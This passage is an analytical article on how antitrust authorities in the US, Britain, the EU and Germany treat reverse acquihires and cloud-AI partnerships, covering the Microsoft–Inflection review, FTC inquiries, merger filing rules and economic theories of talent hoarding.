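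The director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition has publicly suggested a bolder approach, counting the employees themselves as assets under the filing rules. Like ICLE, Quillian objected that labour is not a commodity. He also saw an awkward conflict with the FTC's support for workers' freedom to change jobs. An agency might avoid much of this objection by focusing on the licence and the startup's promise not to sue over the hiring. The startup sells both, and their value doesn't depend on treating workers as property.

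If a court accepts that there was an acquisition, the agency still has to show probable harm. In a September article on Section 7 for NAAG, Elizabeth Tran is optimistic that existing law can handle this. Tran was a law student clerking there for the summer, so the article is not an official position of the state attorneys general. Tran lists the evidence a court could use: the startup's valuation and funding, its plans for new products, what customers thought of it, and what both companies wrote about it before the deal. A court could also ask whether the startup kept enough people, technology and money to continue on its earlier course.

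The panel was more sceptical. Christopher Stanton, an economist at Harvard Business School, said it was hard to model convincingly what a startup would have become, because even very innovative ones often fail. Laura-Lucia Richter, an economist at Google, which made two of the deals in the table, argued that the benefits of combining talent with a large firm's resources usually prevail.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Tran accepts that a reverse acquihire can speed up innovation and that news reports alone cannot establish its effect on competition. The panellists mainly doubted whether an agency could prove its forecast, rather than whether the law allows one. Better evidence would help with both problems, and much of it is in the companies' own files. A merger filing gives officials some of that material before the deal closes. Without a filing, they have to find out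 about the deal and then request the material.

### The US inquiries so far

The FTC opened an investigation in June 2024 into whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review. A month later, the agency began asking Amazon informal questions about Adept, after senators complained about that deal. The Justice Department's inquiry into Google and Character.AI became public in May 2025. In February 2026, Warren and colleagues described the Character.AI inquiry as still under way and gave no outcome for the other two. None of the three has led to a publicly known lawsuit or settlement. Outsiders can infer little from this about what the officials found, because an agency can drop an investigation without giving a reason.

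The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it. Stanciuc, drawing on a New York Times report, writes that the department could seek fines if it finds wrongdoing but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. To win, the department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, and its engineers are free to leave. If a fine is the likely worst outcome, the inquiry gives other buyers little reason to avoid similar deals.

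### New filing rules

The agencies' other option is to change the rules for everyone. Their last attempt to overhaul merger filings would have done little about reverse acquihires, because it changed what companies must include in a filing, and a buyer that thinks its deal needs no filing could ignore both the old form and the new one. The expanded form, in force from February 2025, required companies to explain the purpose of a deal, describe where their businesses overlapped and hand over more documents. The FTC estimated that it added 68 hours of work to the average filing. A federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later, and an appeals court refused to keep it in force while the FTC appealed. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies went back to the shorter form, though companies may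 still choose the longer one.

The consultation that followed in March asked about such deals. The FTC (2026) and the Justice Department wrote that some deals "may be structured to avoid" reporting even when they could seriously affect competition. Comments closed on 26 May. Engine expects a new rule whatever happens in the appeal, because the agencies have called the old form inadequate for modern mergers.

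The rule will be hard to write. Davis Polk's *Antitrust Agencies Request Public Comment* (2026) repeats Engine's warning about a loose definition. Besides setting a minimum payment, the agencies could limit the rule to buyers that take a licence and hire a large part of the team under connected agreements.

New state filing rules do not fill the gap, because they cover only deals that already need a federal filing. Engine notes that Washington, Colorado and California now make companies send the state attorney general a copy of that filing, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day in California.

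## Whether the deals reduce competition

A deal can count as a merger without harming competition. British, EU and German authorities all saw Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger or takeover, but only Britain's CMA examined its effects. According to *UK Merger Control* (2024), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, no competition authority had published a decision on such a deal before the CMA did.

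### Microsoft and Inflection under three legal systems

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise means the activities of a business, or part of them, so the company itself need not change hands. The law does not cover buying "bare assets", such as equipment or staff that anyone could find on the open market. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets from Inflection, because each employee had chosen to resign, no job offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others.

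The CMA asked instead whether Inflection's work had continued inside Microsoft. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so rights to it soon lose their value without people who can keep developing it. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to make up an enterprise, and that access to Inflection's intellectual property strengthened the case. Microsoft had gained a group with shared projects and ways of working that could start on Copilot immediately and continue at least Inflection's consumer work there. The job offers were also less independent than Microsoft suggested, because Microsoft made them only after it had the waiver of legal claims.

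This reasoning supports ProMarket's argument that antitrust should not treat hiring a rival's whole team as ordinary hiring. A team that already works together is worth more than the same people recruited one by one from different places. It is less clear whether the argument covers smaller groups. Google took about 30 of Character.AI's 130 staff, and an authority would have to show that such a small group carried on part of the business.

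The CMA also needed a link to Britain. Inflection earned too little there, so the CMA used a second test, which requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some product. It counted OpenAI as part of Microsoft and measured UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. Microsoft and OpenAI had well over half of the visits, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added less than 5%.

The evidence suggested that the deal would do little harm to competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Its visits barely grew in early 2024, while those of many rivals rose markedly. Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, but most competitors knew little about this feature, and the CMA thought they could copy Pi's features if users came to value them. Inflection had also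 begun offering its underlying model to businesses, but the CMA found no potential customer that saw an advantage in it over established suppliers. The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024.

The timetable of the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) is relevant to the argument about speed. The formal inquiry took seven weeks, but it began almost four months after Microsoft announced the deal, and Microsoft had the team throughout.

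The European Commission regarded the deal as a "concentration", which Haekens explains as a lasting change of control over all or part of a business, including one made by contract. But the deal did not meet the EU's own thresholds, so the Commission depended on requests from member states, and seven had asked it to step in. On 3 September 2024, in a case about Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail, the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer a deal they have no power to review themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, as the European Commission (2024) announced two weeks later.

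Germany came closer to a review because its law can cover expensive purchases of companies with little revenue. Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring and the licence terms as a de facto takeover worth more than the law's €400 million threshold. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had too few users there.

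Officials elsewhere saw a gap in the law. Martijn Snoep, the head of the Dutch competition authority, said an investigation had been warranted and asked for a new power to review such deals, according to PYMNTS's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. The law firm Noerr reports that Andreas Mundt, the head of the German authority, wants to lower the threshold to €300 million and count a company's potential future business in Germany. Only the second change could have let the German authority review the Inflection deal, and Noerr warns that change would make the rule less predictable.

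The British clearance is fairly strong evidence that the Inflection deal did not substantially reduce competition. The CMA needed only a "realistic prospect" of a substantial loss of competition to order a deeper investigation, and it did not find one. The decision is weaker evidence about whether a struggling startup could become a stronger competitor. Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable with those of many competitors, and two competitors named Inflection's engineers and leaders as its main strength. But outside companies gave the CMA no evidence on whether Inflection could have grown stronger, and nobody proposed a different account of what would have happened without the deal.

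The clearance also can't be generalized to deals with stronger startups. By the CMA's figures, Character.AI had 5–10% of UK chatbot visits in early 2024 and Google's Gemini had 10–20%, so Google's August 2024 deal with Character.AI involved a much more popular rival than Pi. However, Google did not take over Character.AI's chatbot. Groq and Scale AI work in other markets, so a decision about chatbots and their underlying models is little guide to deals with either company.

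### Losing a future competitor

The CMA tested the most familiar theory of harm, that a deal removes a nascent competitor. Its guidelines do not require proof that the startup's next product would have succeeded, because the effort to develop it can push established firms to improve, and a merger can end that pressure.

Haekens thinks reverse acquihires do remove future rivals, but accepts that competition loses nothing if the startup would have closed anyway. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) give a rough measure of how often buyers set out to stop a future rival, but only for the drug industry, where they classed 5.3–7.4% of acquisitions as killer acquisitions. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, cite that figure as a reason for authorities to look harder at startup deals. It also implies that most of the drug acquisitions had another purpose.

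Among the deals in the table, Groq's fits the theory best, because its chips competed with Nvidia's and OpenAI had shown interest in them. Groq's new funding shows that investors still expect something from the company, but it doesn't show that Groq can match Nvidia without the engineers who left. Windsurf is a weaker example because its product survived under Cognition.

### Talent hoarding

A deal may do harm even if the startup would never have competed with the buyer. Benkert and colleagues model two equal rivals and a startup in an unrelated market. Either rival can buy the startup for its staff, but each knows only how well the staff would suit it, not how well they would suit the other. One rival discovers the startup first, and if it doesn't buy, the other gets a chance to.

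The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model. Each rival earns $100 million. The startup earns $20 million and will sell for $20 million. Firm A finds the startup first but would be a poor fit for it.

| What happens | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys the startup | $100m | $100m |
| A buys it and is a poor fit | $90m ($110m less the price) | $95m |
| B buys it and is a good fit | $70m | $120m ($140m less the price) |

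Taken alone, the purchase leaves A $10 million worse off. But if A doesn't buy the team and it turns out to be a good fit at B, B will buy it and A will lose $30 million. A should therefore buy whenever it thinks the chance of a good fit at B is at least one in three. At a 50% chance, A earns $90 million by buying and an average of $85 million by not buying.

Talent hoarding of this kind wastes the team's abilities. A and the startup earned $120 million between them as separate companies, but only $110 million once combined. B could have made $140 million with the same people. If A had bought a patent, it could have licensed it to B and shared the gain. But A cannot license its employees, so the non-exclusive licences in these deals do nothing to solve the problem.

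The effect on consumers is harder to predict. They lose the startup's product but gain something from a more efficient buyer, even when the fit is poor. If good fits leave consumers better off overall and poor fits leave them worse off, banning all such deals helps consumers, on average, only when the chance of a good fit is moderate. When good fits are rare, A has little to fear from B and does not hoard. When they are common, most of the deals a ban would stop are good fits.

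Some of the conditions that encourage hoarding are present in AI. Hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger. It is less likely when several firms know about the startup and bid at once, or when the startup can hold out for a high price. Benkert and colleagues assume that firms discover startups one at a time, and they support this with the FTC's study of earlier technology acquisitions, in which about 65% of the deals cost less than $25 million. The deals in the table cost far more and involved well-known startups, one of which, Windsurf, had another interested buyer. The model therefore suits small, early deals better than the ones that have drawn most attention. Benkert and colleagues themselves suggest that talent deals may not need as much scrutiny as conventional mergers.

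Defenders reply that a firm cannot hoard people who are free to resign. Two studies that Benkert and colleagues cite, by Ng and Stuart (2021) and by Verginer and co-authors (2022), support the defenders' point that acquihired staff leave at a higher rate. Other research suggests that these employees prefer working at startups or do not share the buyer's plans. This makes permanent hoarding unlikely. But leads in AI can last only months, so keeping a team away from a rival for a year might be enough to reduce competition. Not all departures are resignations, either. When Benkert and colleagues add a possible recession to their model, firms that hoard hire more people in good times and may then lay more of them off.

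A second reply is that wasteful hiring is not in itself an antitrust harm. A company that overpays for people it cannot use well mainly hurts its own shareholders, and in the model both rivals keep competing after the deal. This is a good objection to a general ban on hoarding, but it is less convincing when a dominant firm hires a team mainly to keep a challenger weak, because the firm is then paying so much in order to damage the challenger.

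### Employer power over wages

Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke offer a different reason to buy a company for its staff. In their model, as Benkert and colleagues and Haekens summarise it, the purchase removes the competing employer that matters most to those workers, so the buyer can pay them less.

An engineer's skills might be worth $500,000 a year to a startup and to one large firm, but only $300,000 to anyone else. While the two compete for the engineer, they will bid the salary up towards $500,000. Once the large firm owns the startup, it needs to offer only slightly more than $300,000. Hiring the engineer directly would not have this effect, because the startup could make a counter-offer.

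The theory therefore fits an ordinary acquihire better than a reverse one, which leaves the startup in existence. It could still apply if the startup is too depleted to hire anyone, as Adept probably was. The available evidence on AI pay mostly suggests that employers still compete for staff. The CMA saw Microsoft's willingness to hire Inflection's people individually as consistent with a competitive market for AI staff, and companies have offered senior people very large pay packages. Scarce skills strengthen a worker's position as long as several employers want them, so the worry would become more serious if only two or three companies could still afford to train leading models.

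### What the FTC learned about partnerships

Benkert and colleagues also find that a minority stake can replace an acquihire if it lets the investor block a sale to a competitor. In their model, each such stake wastes less than a full purchase, but firms buy these stakes more often.

The best evidence on actual contracts is the FTC's 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, or about $24 billion in all. Much of this money was to return to the investors, because the developers agreed to spend billions on the investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google.

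FTC staff first considered whether partnerships make it harder for other developers to get computing power. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. These documents are good evidence of a shortage. But chips were scarce everywhere at the time, so the documents do not establish that a cloud company turned startups away to protect its partner.

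Staff also found that developers may struggle to change suppliers. Some contracts limited developers' dealings with other cloud companies, and the technical work of switching can take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Developers that write their software for Amazon's or Google's own AI chips face a further obstacle, because they can rent those chips only from the company that designed them.

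The FTC's most troubling findings concern sensitive information. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's revenue changed from week to week. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The FTC withheld the names, so outsiders cannot tell which partnerships these were.

The documents suggest two quite different effects on competition. One investor described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which would eventually add a competitor, though partly at the partner's expense. In another document, executives agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" by also developing their own models. If an investor drops its own project for that reason, the market may lose a competitor even though the startup remains independent.

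The developers also gained a lot, including discounted computing, engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. FTC staff did not try to determine which effect was larger. They had documents from only five companies, collected up to September 2024, and wrote that assessing competition would need evidence from others in the market.

The two Republican commissioners at the time voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the large technology firms. He saw this as a reason not to rush into regulation, but also to make sure those firms did not blunt the challenge by controlling AI developers.

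Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections but said the report left no doubt about the influence of Google, Amazon and Microsoft on AI markets. She suggested that a future study could examine whether agreements between such companies lead to products that restrict free speech. Neither commissioner objected to the section describing the contracts, which contains the evidence on revenue data, model outputs and cloud spending. Their criticism therefore applies more to the report's predictions than to the facts behind them.

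### The British partnership decisions

The CMA looked at four partnerships and did not open a full investigation into any of them. It decided each case on whether British merger law applied, so it did not assess the effect on competition.

The lowest level of control that can trigger a British merger review is "material influence" over another company's policy. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) ended in May 2024, a day after its formal launch, because Microsoft did not have that influence over Mistral, a French AI developer, as the law firm Weil explains. In September, the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic's British business was too small. In November, it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic.

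OpenAI was the hardest case. Macfarlanes explains that the CMA believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so there would be a new merger only if that influence had grown into control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025) concluded that it had not. An investor can therefore gain influence while a developer is small and face no review when the developer becomes important, unless the investor's control also increases.

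The partnerships have since become less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs and gave Microsoft about 27% of a restructured OpenAI. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which planned to invest up to $5 billion in return.

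These changes ease the worry that one cloud company could control a developer by being its only supplier. They do less to address long spending commitments, which have become far larger. They also gave Microsoft a financial interest in two competing developers, so an antitrust authority would have to consider whether a shared investor weakens their rivalry or learns both companies' secrets.
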